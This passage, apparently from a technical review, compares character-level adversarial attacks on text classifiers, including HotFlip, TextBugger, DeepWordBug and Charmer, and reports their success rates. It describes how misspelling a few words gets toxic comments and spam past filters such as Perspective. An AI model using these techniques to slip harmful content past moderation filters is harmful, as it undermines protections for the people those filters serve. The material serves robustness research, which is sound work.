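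The saving depends on how accurate the gradient's estimate is. The previous section showed that a gradient can misjudge a large jump between word vectors, and the gradient baseline of Gao and colleagues did poorly. They report an average accuracy loss of 16%, but one entry doesn't match its own accuracy figures, and correcting it gives 21%. However, their baseline only ranked positions by the size of the gradient. HotFlip uses the gradient to compare particular replacements, recomputes it after every edit and keeps several candidates, so an early mistake does less harm.

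### HotFlip's results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items. They used the classifier from the previous section, which has word vectors built from characters and a two-layer LSTM with 500 hidden units. It mislabels 8.27% of the unaltered test items.

The attack ran on a tenth of the test set with a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters in an item. It rejected any edit that produced a word in the vocabulary, since such edits are more likely to change the meaning. This rule still let "ships" become "hips", presumably because "hips" was not in the vocabulary.

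An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the wrong label with at least a set confidence. Even when the required confidence was 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high. In a separate experiment on the full test set, with substitutions only and no confidence requirement, the success rate was 98.16%.

At a confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. That is about ten characters in a 240-character item, so the single-character examples from the previous section are among the easier cases. About 80% of the edits were substitutions, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

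For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a black-box search that tries random character changes and keeps the harmful ones. This is a stronger baseline than random typos because it uses the classifier's output. They show its success only as a curve, which lies well below HotFlip's.

The edits affected people much less than the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed each of 600 items, half of them altered, to at least three crowd workers. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the altered ones. The researchers had selected the items so that the classifier labelled all of them correctly before the attack and mislabelled all 300 altered ones.

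HotFlip can also replace whole words, but it then needs strict rules to preserve the meaning. Using rules on similarity and part of speech, Ebrahimi and colleagues found one- or two-word attacks for only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those a word-level convolutional network had labelled correctly.

### TextBugger tries several misspellings

DeepWordBug chooses letters at random once it has found a word. TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tries five changes to each important word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most:

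| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | "foolish" to "f oolish" |
| Delete a letter, but not the first or last | "foolish" to "folish" |
| Swap two neighbouring letters inside the word | "foolish" to "fooilsh" |
| Substitute a similar-looking character or a neighbouring key | "foolish" to "fo0lish" |
| Replace the word with a similar one | "foolish" to "silly" |

TextBugger is not a purely character-level attack, because it can also replace whole words. For a word-level model, deleting, swapping or substituting characters usually produces the same input, the unknown token. Adding a space can instead produce two tokens, and replacing the word gives the model a different known word. These last two options may explain part of TextBugger's advantage, in addition to its better choice among misspellings.

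With white-box access, TextBugger ranks words by their gradients. In the black-box version, it first submits each sentence separately and drops those whose label differs from the whole text's. It then starts with the sentence classified with the highest confidence and ranks its words by deleting them one at a time. For a review of ten sentences with twenty words each, ranking the sentences takes 10 queries, and ranking the words in one sentence takes about 20 more. Ranking every word at the start would take about 200. The attack stops if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning between the original and edited text falls to 0.8 or below.

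On long film reviews, the white-box version succeeded on 86.7% of the texts that an LSTM had labelled correctly, while changing 6.9% of the words. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded on 0.8%. The black-box version beat DeepWordBug on all ten commercial and public sentiment classifiers tested. On Amazon's service, for example, it succeeded on every long review in about 5 seconds each, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 68.1% in about 44 seconds each.

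### A network that imitates HotFlip

HotFlip runs a new search for every text and needs the classifier's gradients. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) removed both limitations in *White-to-Black* by training a second network to imitate HotFlip, a technique known as distillation.

The researchers began with their own toxicity classifier, a two-layer GRU that reads Wikipedia comments character by character in both directions. They used HotFlip to substitute characters in its 13,815 toxic training comments until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each substitution became a training example, with the text before the edit as the input and the position and new character as the target output. They trained an LSTM on 46,000 to 64,000 of these examples, depending on the version, to predict the next edit in a single forward pass, which takes 12 milliseconds.

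The table shows how many substitutions each method needed to change the GRU's label. The second column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeat the same swear words. HotFlip+ is a slower variant that uses gradients to shorten the list of candidates and then runs the classifier on those that remain, because the substitution ranked first by gradient may not be the most damaging.

| Method | Substitutions, all comments | Without repeated swear words | Time per attack, relative to the imitator |
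|---|---|---|---|
| Random position and character | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| Imitator trained on HotFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

The imitator needs slightly more edits than HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10, but it is 19 to 39 times faster. Most comments need about two substitutions whatever the beam size. A larger beam helps with the other 15%, for which the averages in the table imply roughly 79 substitutions with a beam of 1 and 18 with a beam of 5. These comments contain many words that each support the "toxic" label, and the attack has to disable most of them before the label changes.

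Gil and colleagues also tried substituting a random character at the position that the GRU's attention layer weighted most. This took 70.6 substitutions on average, more than choosing positions at random.

The imitator doesn't need gradients, so it can attack a classifier it has never seen if the same edits work there. Edits often transfer between classifiers. Those that Gao and colleagues found on one word-level LSTM lowered the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Gil and colleagues edited 136 toxic comments until their own GRU no longer classified them as toxic, then submitted them to Google's Perspective. After five substitutions per comment, the average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", though some of these only moved to "uncertain" (0.3 to 0.7). In a separate test with 150 sentences, people judged attacked comments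 to be toxic almost as often as unaltered ones (87.6% against 89.8%).

### When greedy search is good enough

Greedy search works well if the edits don't depend much on one another. Lei and colleagues made this precise. Let $S$ be the set of positions that the attacker may change, and let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that changes at those positions can produce. The function $f$ is submodular if an extra position helps less when the attacker already has more positions. For any set $X$ contained in a larger set $Y$, and any position $i$ outside $Y$,

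$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y).$$

Allowing more positions never lowers $f$. If $f$ is also submodular, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with the same number of positions.

Lei and colleagues proved that this holds for a recurrent network, but under strong assumptions. The hidden state has to be a single number, the weight on the previous state and the output weight have to be positive, and the squashing function must never decrease or get steeper (that is, it must be concave). The LSTMs used in text classification have hundreds of numbers in their state. Tanh and the sigmoid function also fail the concavity requirement for negative inputs.

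The condition can fail under the four-word network's formula. Suppose a text has two words with inputs of −1.5 each, which gives a last state of −0.98. Turning only the first word into the unknown token raises the last state by 0.08, and turning only the second raises it by 0.31. Turning both raises it by 0.98, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. One edit moves the state off the flat part of the tanh curve, so the other edit has a larger effect.

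The guarantee also applies to the score, not the label. Suppose the best edits would raise the wrong label's probability from 0.10 to 0.70 in a two-label task. Greedy search might reach only 0.48, which would leave the label unchanged. Insertions and deletions also don't fit the setting directly, because they shift all later characters.

Lei and colleagues replaced words and sentences with paraphrases. Their word-level search uses gradients to pick five words at a time, then runs the classifier on every combination of replacements for them. The search succeeded on 45.4% of texts against a convolutional network that detects fake news, replacing up to 20% of the words. A greedy search that tested one word at a time succeeded on 28.4%, and a search that used only the gradient succeeded on 12.8%. As with HotFlip+, it helped to narrow the options with a quick estimate and then run the classifier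 to choose among them.

### Charmer and the meaning of a failed attack

Charmer, the 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, narrows the choice of edits without using gradients. It puts a space in each of the $2L+1$ places (or removes the space if there is one) and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It keeps the 20 most sensitive places, tries every symbol in each, and makes the most harmful edit. Then it ranks the places again, because the first edit may have changed which ones matter. It stops as soon as the label changes.

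For five edits to the text of 600 characters, which we can assume has about 100 words, the costs compare as follows:

| Search | Runs of the classifier | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, replace-one score | about 100 | no |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | about 50 forward and 50 backward | yes |
| Charmer | about 13,000 | no |
| Greedy search over every single edit | about 430,000 | no |
| Beam of 10 over every substitution | about 2.1 million | no |

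Charmer's extra queries make a large difference. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several attacks on the same BERT classifier for AG's News:

| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Charmer, one place per step | 95.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Charmer, 20 places per step | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

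TextBugger alone would have found no successful attack on about half of the texts, yet nearly all of them had one, usually with fewer edits. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that text, because the altered text is a counterexample, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing among the few candidates it tried.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues got these results on Transformers and didn't test recurrent networks. Charmer uses only the classifier's output scores, so it would also run on an LSTM. The older success rates for LSTMs are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

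A stronger search could also find more edits that change the meaning, such as "not funny" to "now funny", but this probably explains little of Charmer's success. In a test on film-review sentences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues barred it from changing words shorter than four characters, the first or last letter of a word, or the same word twice, and let it use only lowercase letters. It still succeeded against 96.65% of the sentences, compared with 100% without these rules.

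Such rules matter much more when a defence relies on them. With one defence, Charmer's success rate rose from 0.96% under the full set of rules to 98.09% when the attacker could also use characters other than lowercase letters.

An attack can also fail because it relies on gradients, which did poorly at identifying the most important words in Gao and colleagues' encyclopedia dataset.

If only one edit is allowed, a researcher can find the most damaging one by running the classifier on all 85,000 or so altered texts. As more edits are allowed, there are soon too many altered texts to test, and only a robustness certificate can rule out an attack that no search has found.

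## Which real-text tasks are used, and how much accuracy is lost on each?

Researchers have tested character edits mainly on five tasks: sorting news and questions by topic, sorting encyclopedia entries by category, judging the sentiment of reviews, filtering spam, and detecting toxic comments. On most of the datasets below, a few dozen well-chosen edits reduce a word-level LSTM's accuracy to chance or below. It is hard to say which task loses the most accuracy, because the datasets differ in text length and number of labels, and the studies allow different numbers of edits.

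### The tasks and their datasets

The standard news dataset is AG's News, whose items average about 41 words and belong to one of four topics (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech). Yahoo! Answers contains questions and their answers, sorted into ten topics. Random guessing would score 25% on AG's News and 10% on Yahoo! Answers.

Ontology classification is the task of identifying what kind of thing a text describes. The DBPedia dataset has short descriptions from Wikipedia in 14 categories, such as company, athlete, village and plant, so random guessing would score about 7%. Many entries name their category in the first sentence, which probably makes this the easiest of the tasks on unedited text.

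For sentiment, most studies use product reviews from Amazon, business reviews from Yelp or film reviews. The Amazon and Yelp datasets each come in a "full" version, labelled from one to five stars, and a "polarity" version, labelled positive or negative. Guessing scores 20% on the full versions and 50% on the polarity versions. The two film datasets, IMDB and MR, also have two labels. IMDB has 50,000 reviews averaging 216 words, while MR, from the website Rotten Tomatoes, has 10,662 sentences and snippets averaging 32 words, by the count of Li and colleagues.

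The usual spam dataset mixes spam with legitimate emails from Enron, an American energy company. The emails average 190 words, and about half are spam.

Accuracy is a poor measure for classifying toxic comments, which often come from Wikipedia's discussion pages. If one comment in ten is toxic, a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic is 90% accurate but catches no toxic comments. Attackers also have only one aim, to get toxic comments past the filter. Gil and colleagues therefore counted substitutions instead of measuring accuracy.

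Toxicity classifiers can depend on very few words. In one example from Li and colleagues, a commenter asks whether only registered users can report problems, complains about a block, and uses three swear words near the end. Google's Perspective rated the comment 92% toxic. After TextBugger altered those three words, Perspective rated it 78% non-toxic. Google doesn't publish the model's structure, so it may not be a recurrent network.

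### DeepWordBug's results on eight datasets

Gao and colleagues made the widest comparison for a recurrent classifier, attacking a bidirectional word-level LSTM on eight datasets with up to 30 edits per text. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in per cent on unedited texts, after misspelling randomly chosen words, and after misspelling the words ranked highest by the temporal tail score. The last column gives the relative loss in accuracy from misspelling the highest-ranked words.

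| Dataset | Labels | Random guessing | Unedited | Random words | Chosen words | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 4 | 25 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 21.3 | 76% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 10 | 73.4 | 65.7 | 26.5 | 64% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 7 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 28.5 | 71% |
| Amazon, full | 5 | 20 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 17.0 | 73% |
| Amazon, polarity | 2 | 50 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 42.6 | 55% |
| Yelp, full | 5 | 20 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 20.8 | 68% |
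| Yelp, polarity | 2 | 50 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 34.5 | 64% |
| Enron spam | 2 | 50 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 25.8 | 73% |

Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy falls from 84.6% to 27.1%. This is the 68% relative loss that the paper gives as its main result. (Its abstract gives 63%, which is the average for the replace-one score.)

The datasets differ clearly when accuracy under attack is compared with random guessing, although their relative losses look fairly similar. The Enron and Yelp polarity classifiers fall 24 and 15 percentage points below guessing, while those for DBPedia and Yahoo! Answers stay 21 and 16 points above it. With two labels, every error assigns the other label, so an attacker can push accuracy far below 50%. Accuracy has much less room to fall below the guessing rate when there are 14 labels.

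Successful edits can also make a classifier assign the wrong label with high probability. On the Enron emails, the LSTM gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9 after 90% of these edits. On every dataset, the wrong label's probability was at least 0.2 above the guessing rate for at least half of the successful edits.

The wrong entry for the gradient method, mentioned earlier, is for AG's News. The paper lists a relative loss of 10.13%, but the accuracies beside it, 90.5% and 48.5%, give 46%. Somebody probably copied the figure from the row below, for Amazon's full version, where 10.13% matches the accuracies.

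### Are the random edits a fair comparison?

Random misspellings cause an average accuracy loss of 7%, but more than half of that comes from the Enron dataset. The median loss is 2.6%, so they appear to have almost no effect on most of the datasets.

For AG's News this is suspicious, as an earlier section mentioned, because 30 misspelled words would leave only about 11 intact in an average item. Suppose three words in an item of 41 words indicate its topic, and the classifier needs at least one of them. Thirty random misspellings would hit all three in

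$$\frac{30}{41}\cdot\frac{29}{40}\cdot\frac{28}{39} \approx 0.38$$

or 38% of cases. To bring that down to the reported loss of 1.3%, an item would need about a dozen such words, each sufficient on its own. That isn't impossible, since many words in a sports report are about sport. But the classifier would also have to ignore 30 unknown tokens, which is unlikely given the earlier results on function words.

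The random baseline looks even stranger on Enron, where 30 edits change a much smaller share of the words but accuracy still falls by 30%. This may be partly because the unknown token is biased towards "spam" in the Enron data. Gao and colleagues found hardly any such bias in AG's News.

An earlier version of the paper used a budget of 20 words per text. It reports that changing 20 random words hardly affected results on either IMDB reviews or Enron emails. If that is right, changing ten more random words should not raise the loss on Enron to 30%, unless something else changed between the versions, such as the classifier or how words were misspelled. Neither budget explains the AG's News figure, so it still seems most likely that the random method didn't use its full budget.

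Li and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they changed almost the same share of words in both conditions. On the short MR texts, changing 10% of the words at random made an LSTM misclassify 1.8% of the texts it had previously classified correctly. TextBugger changed 10.2% of the words and made it misclassify 80.2%. Some of this gap comes from TextBugger's wider range of changes, but most of it probably comes from how TextBugger chooses which words to change.

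### TextBugger's results on short and long reviews

The same LSTM design is used on both film datasets, which have two labels each and a similar subject, so short texts can be compared with long ones. The last row of this table is calculated from the accuracy and the success rate.

| | MR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 32 | 216 |
| Accuracy on unedited texts | 80.1% | 90.7% |
| Success rate, 10% of words at random | 1.8% | 0.8% |
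| Success rate, TextBugger | 80.2% | 86.7% |
| Share of words TextBugger changed | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | about 16% | about 12% |

On average, TextBugger changed about three words in an MR snippet and about 15 in an IMDB review, though those 15 were a smaller share of the text. This fits the earlier finding that these networks roughly count positive and negative words. A long review has more of these words for an attacker to disable, but also more neutral words that the attacker can leave alone.

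Li and colleagues also compared two older white-box methods, which shift a word's vector in a harmful direction and then pick the nearest real word. These succeeded on only 24% to 32% of the texts across methods and datasets. Testing the LSTM with these two methods alone would have made it look far more robust on both datasets.

In the earlier version of DeepWordBug, changing 20 words per IMDB review, about 9% of the average length, lowered a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 86% to about 26%, a relative loss of 70%. TextBugger had a higher success rate, 86.7%, and changed fewer words, but it had access to the model's gradients in this test and DeepWordBug did not. The LSTMs were also different, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between the two attacks.

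### Edits found on one LSTM also work on others

If the accuracy loss comes from changing a few words that any classifier for the task would rely on, other classifiers should misclassify the same edited texts too. Gao and colleagues tested this with four word-level LSTMs, two that process the text in one direction and two that process it in both. In each pair, one model started training with random word vectors and the other with pre-trained vectors, which already reflect how words are used in a large collection of text.

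The table shows results from the earlier version of the paper, with 20 changed words per text. Each row is the LSTM the attack used to find its edits, and each column is the LSTM that classified the edited texts. The dataset is apparently IMDB, since the first two diagonal figures match the IMDB results.

| Edits found on | One direction, random start | Two directions, random start | One direction, pre-trained | Two directions, pre-trained |
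|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, random start | 41.6% | 37.5% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
| Two directions, random start | 38.2% | 25.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| One direction, pre-trained | 39.1% | 30.9% | 41.4% | 44.7% |
| Two directions, pre-trained | 40.7% | 32.6% | 45.1% | 44.6% |

The LSTM in the first column scores between 38% and 42% whichever model the edits were found on, and edits found on the LSTM itself do slightly less damage than the others. In this case, an attacker without access to the real classifier would do at least as much damage by finding edits on a substitute.

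Edits found on the networks with random starting vectors work less well on those with pre-trained vectors, which still score 50% to 61%. Perhaps pre-trained vectors help a network use rarer words of praise or complaint that the other networks had hardly learned, and the attack left those words alone. Edits found on the networks with pre-trained vectors work just as well on those with random starting vectors.

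The 20% to 50% range given earlier for transferred edits comes from the later version, which allowed up to 30 edits. All of these networks read whole words, so a misspelling missing from one network's dictionary is almost certainly missing from the others. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same edits would fool a classifier that reads characters.

### What do the losses depend on?

The Amazon and Yelp datasets show the effect of the number of labels best, because each has two versions with the same kind of text. The relative loss in accuracy is higher with five labels than with fewer (73% against 55% for Amazon, 68% against 64% for Yelp), but the loss in percentage points is lower (45 against 53 for Amazon, 44 against 61 for Yelp). The five-label classifiers have less accuracy to lose, since they misclassify more than a third of the unedited reviews.

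A successful attack is also more serious in the polarity version, even where the relative loss in accuracy is smaller, because every error turns praise into criticism or the reverse. In the five-star version, changing a prediction from five stars to four counts as a full error, although a human reader might also hesitate between the two.

Relative accuracy loss varies much less than text length across these datasets. The limit of 30 edits covers 74% of the words in an average AG's News item, 16% in an Enron email, and about 17% in a Yelp review, assuming the 175-word average from Maheswaranathan and colleagues. The relative losses are 76% on AG's News, 73% on Enron, and 64% to 68% on Yelp. The attack doesn't need most of its 30 edits on a short news item, and on a longer text 30 are usually enough to reach the words that most affect the classification. A limit of three or four edits would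 probably show a much larger difference between short and long texts.

Li and colleagues tested how text length affects TextBugger on the online sentiment services of Google, IBM and Microsoft, using texts of up to 200 words. The attack's success rate hardly changed with length. But TextBugger has no fixed number of edits, and it changed more words in longer texts on the IBM and Microsoft services. Confidence scores also moved less for longer texts on the Google and IBM services. A longer text may therefore give some protection against an attacker with a fixed number of edits, though it gives little against one with no such limit.

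Reliance on a few words is the best-supported explanation of the three. It explains both the gap between random and chosen edits on MR and the success of edits found on other networks. However, it is difficult to use it to rank the tasks because no study here measured how many words each classifier relies on.

The ranking of datasets by accuracy loss also depends on how the attack chooses which words to change. Enron has the second-highest relative loss of the eight datasets (73%) with the temporal tail score, but the lowest (50%) with the combined score. On Yelp polarity, accuracy after the attack ranges from 34.5% to 70.2% across the four scores. A low loss on one dataset may therefore only mean that the score ranks that dataset's words badly. There is no good evidence that spam filters, for example, are more fragile than news classifiers.

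### Do the edited texts keep their labels?

These losses count as errors only if the original label is still correct after the edits. The available checks suggest that it usually is when the edits are light. HotFlip's edits lowered crowd workers' accuracy by less than two percentage points. Li and colleagues report that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's texts. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment. With only 50 reviews, the true share could be from about 86% to 99%, but even the low end would explain only a small part of a 60-percentage-point loss.

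HotFlip's test also included unedited news items. People disagreed with the official topic of about one in eight of these, so their errors on edited items are often not caused by the edits.

These checks don't cover the heaviest edits. HotFlip changed about 4% of the characters on average, while DeepWordBug may misspell 30 words in a text of 41. Gao and colleagues call readability subjective and expect most readers to understand their examples. They cite a psychological study in which people could read text with jumbled letters, though about 11% more slowly. But that study only rearranged letters, while DeepWordBug's main results come from substitutions, which replace a letter with a wrong one.

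In one of the paper's examples, the LSTM gave a spam score of 0.002 to an ordinary work email about mapping a gas system in east Texas. The attack misspelled 14 of the email's 23 words, so that "to the carthage curve" became "tp hte caethage curve", and the score rose to 1. A patient reader can still work out that the email is about gas, but a person who received it might also take it for spam, because spammers often misspell words to get past filters. Since misspelling is itself evidence of spam, it's not entirely unreasonable for a classifier to treat it that way.

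Misspellings rarely change whether a reader would call a comment toxic, as long as the insult stays readable. Star ratings are probably the most affected, because a reader choosing between four and five stars may depend on a single word such as "very". A human check on news topics is weak evidence of whether such a rating survives 30 misspellings.

### The same name can mean different edits

Even studies of the same attack may allow different numbers of edits. The original DeepWordBug paper set a limit of 30 edits, enough to misspell nearly every word of an average MR text. When Li and colleagues ran DeepWordBug for comparison, they let it change 10% of the words, which is about three words in an average MR text and 22 in an average IMDB review.

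The permitted edits differ as well. HotFlip rejects any edit that produces a known word, while TextBugger can replace a word with another known word. In one of TextBugger's successful attacks, "no" became "No". Li and colleagues found that changing capitalization often affected both their own models and the online services, and they suspect that both treat the two forms as different words. A classifier that first converts all text to lower case would be immune to this edit, so the success rate can depend on a preprocessing step that papers may mention only briefly.

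Tran (2026) tries to standardize the definitions with *perturber*, software with a catalogue of 68 text changes in 11 families, each with a name, a description and fixed settings. Tran argues that every robustness study writes its own version of these changes, so "typos" in one paper may not be the same edits as "typos" in another. The catalogue has two entries for typos. One makes general character-level typos, and the other imitates how people mistype, with keyboard slips, doubled letters, missing spaces and common misspellings. There are separate entries for splitting a word with a space (one of TextBugger's five changes), stretching words ("sooo") and replacing letters with digits.

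Random changes depend on a seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. The same text, settings and seed produce the same edited text every time. Tran confirmed this for all the changes that don't use a language model, with 20 repetitions and five seeds. Two researchers could therefore test two different LSTMs on exactly the same misspelled reviews.

Tran also used a large language model to check whether the changes keep the meaning. All the formatting changes passed, but only 74% of those in the family that includes typos and split words did. The test used just six original texts, so these figures are rough, but they show that a change catalogued as "meaning-preserving" can still fail a check. Edit distance alone would not have revealed which changes fail, since it correlated only weakly with the model's ratings (rank correlation of −0.37).

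In an early result from Tran's catalogue, which was built for large language models, swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left each tested model's average accuracy almost unchanged. Yet around fifty of each model's answers changed, with about as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The small loss from random edits on AG's News could also conceal changes that cancel out. The LSTM misclassified 9.5% of the unedited items, so even if the edits had corrected all of them, at most 10.7% of the items could have gone from right to wrong.

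A shared catalogue works for random typos because the edits don't depend on the classifier. DeepWordBug and TextBugger choose their edits based on a particular classifier's output, so the same program with the same seed will produce different texts for two different LSTMs. To compare such attacks, researchers also need to agree on the number of edits, which changes are allowed and how many times the attacker may query the classifier.

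## What do artificial languages with exactly known labels show?

After 30 misspellings are added to a four-star review, nobody can be certain that four stars is still the correct label. Researchers can avoid this problem by training recurrent networks on artificial languages, in which a simple rule gives the correct label of every possible string, so they can determine exactly whether an edit changes the label.

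### Finite automata and the Tomita grammars

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is in one of a fixed number of states. A table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. The strings it accepts form a regular language, so the labels are "accepted" and "rejected". A recurrent network works in much the same way, except that its state is a list of numbers.

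The usual test languages are the seven Tomita grammars, which date from 1982 and use only the symbols 0 and 1. Grammar 4 accepts every string that doesn't contain "000". Its automaton only has to track how many 0s it has just read:

| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 0 just read (start) | one 0 | no 0 | yes |
| One 0 | two 0s | no 0 | yes |
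| Two 0s in a row | failed | no 0 | yes |
| Failed | failed | failed | no |

Grammar 5 accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Its automaton has four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts.

Both grammars accept 10010110, which has eight possible substitutions. Under grammar 5, all eight change the correct label, because each makes the counts of 0s and 1s odd. Under grammar 4, only substitutions at the first and fourth symbols change it, because they produce "000". A network that still accepted the string after every substitution would be right six times out of eight under grammar 4 and wrong every time under grammar 5.

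Insertions and deletions also change the label of every string that grammar 5 accepts. An edit doesn't always change the label of a string the grammar rejects. For example, changing a 1 to a 0 makes "01" acceptable, but the same change leaves "011" rejected.

The two grammars also place opposite demands on memory. Under grammar 4, a substitution that neither creates nor removes a "000" stops affecting the automaton's state at the next 1. Under grammar 5, a substitution changes the state for the rest of the string. A good network should therefore let the substitution's effect fade under grammar 4 but preserve it under grammar 5, which seems harder to learn. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), a one-layer GRU reached 100% accuracy on grammars 1 to 4 and 7, but not on grammar 5 or on grammar 6, which also depends on exact counts.

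### Average edit distance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, measure how close a grammar's accepted and rejected strings are to each other. For a string $x$ of length $N$, let $d(x)$ be the distance to the nearest string of the same length with the other label. With $A_N$ for the accepted strings of that length and $R_N$ for the rejected ones, they compute

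$$D_N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A_N|}\sum_{x \in A_N} d(x) + \frac{1}{|R_N|}\sum_{x \in R_N} d(x)\right)$$

and define the average edit distance as the limit of $D_N$ as the strings get longer.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | $D_8$ | $D_{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.13 | 1.30 |
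| 4 | no "000" | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be missing) | 1.17 | 1.75 |

Wang and colleagues expect a grammar with a small average distance to be harder to learn robustly, since a single edit often separates the two labels. But accepted and rejected strings can have very different distances, which the average doesn't show. Grammar 1 accepts only one string of eight symbols, 11111111, which is one substitution away from a rejected string. The 255 rejected strings are on average about 4.02 substitutions away from 11111111, one for each 0 they contain. The mean of the two distances is 2.51, which makes grammar 1 one of the easiest by this measure, although every substitution in an accepted string changes its label.

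The published values also appear to count only substitutions, despite the name. For example, 01010101 is two edits away from 10101010 (delete the first 0 and add one at the end) but eight substitutions away. Only counting this distance as eight gives Grammar 2 its published value of 2.51.

### Testing every single edit

Wang and colleagues tested LSTMs, GRUs and three other designs. The Elman network is the basic kind of recurrent network, which adds the contributions of the previous state and the current symbol. A second-order network multiplies them instead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives its update as

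$$H_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, H_j^t\, I_k^t\Big),$$

where $H^t$ is the state, $g$ is a sigmoid function, and $I_k^t$ is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for all others. Each symbol therefore selects its own matrix of weights, much as it selects a column in an automaton's table. The fifth design, the multiplicative integration network (MI-RNN), also multiplies the two contributions, but in a simpler way.

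The test starts from a string that the network labels correctly and generates all strings within one edit of it. It uses the grammar's automaton to find and discard those whose correct label differs from the original's. If the network mislabels any of the rest, the original string counts as a failure. A string of 200 symbols has at most about 600 strings within one edit, so a computer can check them all. A pass therefore shows that no single label-preserving edit to that string makes the network mislabel it, which a failed attack on a text classifier does not show.

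The researchers ran 30 trials, each with 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings of 200 symbols. They used only grammars 3, 4 and 7, because under the other four almost every edit to an accepted string changes its label. The table shows the share of strings that passed:

| Grammar and correct label | Second-order | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM | Elman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
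| 3, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 7, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the 30 shares, 25 are 1.00 and four of the other five are at least 0.96. The only severe failure is the Elman network's result on grammar 3. The paper's conclusion in its abstract that "only a few models remain robust" is true if a robust design must have no failures, since only the second-order network and the MI-RNN had none.

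### Did the edit or the length cause the Elman failure?

Wang and colleagues attribute the Elman network's failure to the length of the strings. In a companion paper, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the same group trained and tested networks on grammar 3 with strings of 4 to 12 symbols. If the networks in the robustness test were trained on the same lengths, the test strings were about 17 times as long as the longest training strings. A network that correctly labels every string of up to 12 symbols also correctly labels any edited string within that range, so it can only fail on longer strings.

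The network could score 4% without being especially sensitive to edits, even though it labelled all the test strings correctly before the edit. A string passes only if the network correctly labels every neighbour that keeps the string's label, so there are hundreds of chances for a mistake. Suppose 300 of a string's neighbours keep their label, and the network mislabels 1% of all long accepted strings, edited or not. If these errors were independent, a string would pass with a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, which is close to the observed 4%. Errors on nearly identical strings are not independent, so the true error rate would probably have to be higher than 1% to produce this score.

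To separate the two explanations, we would need the network's error rate on unedited strings of 200 symbols, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Running the same test on strings only slightly longer than those in training would also help.

The Elman network's failures on grammar 3 are all on strings that the grammar accepts, which also fits the length explanation. Once a string contains an odd-length run of 1s followed by an odd-length run of 0s and then another 1, nothing later can make it acceptable. If the network wrongly detects such a violation anywhere in the 200 symbols, it will probably reject the whole string. The same mistake doesn't cause a classification error if the string is already unacceptable.

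### Mistakes that a perfect test score hides

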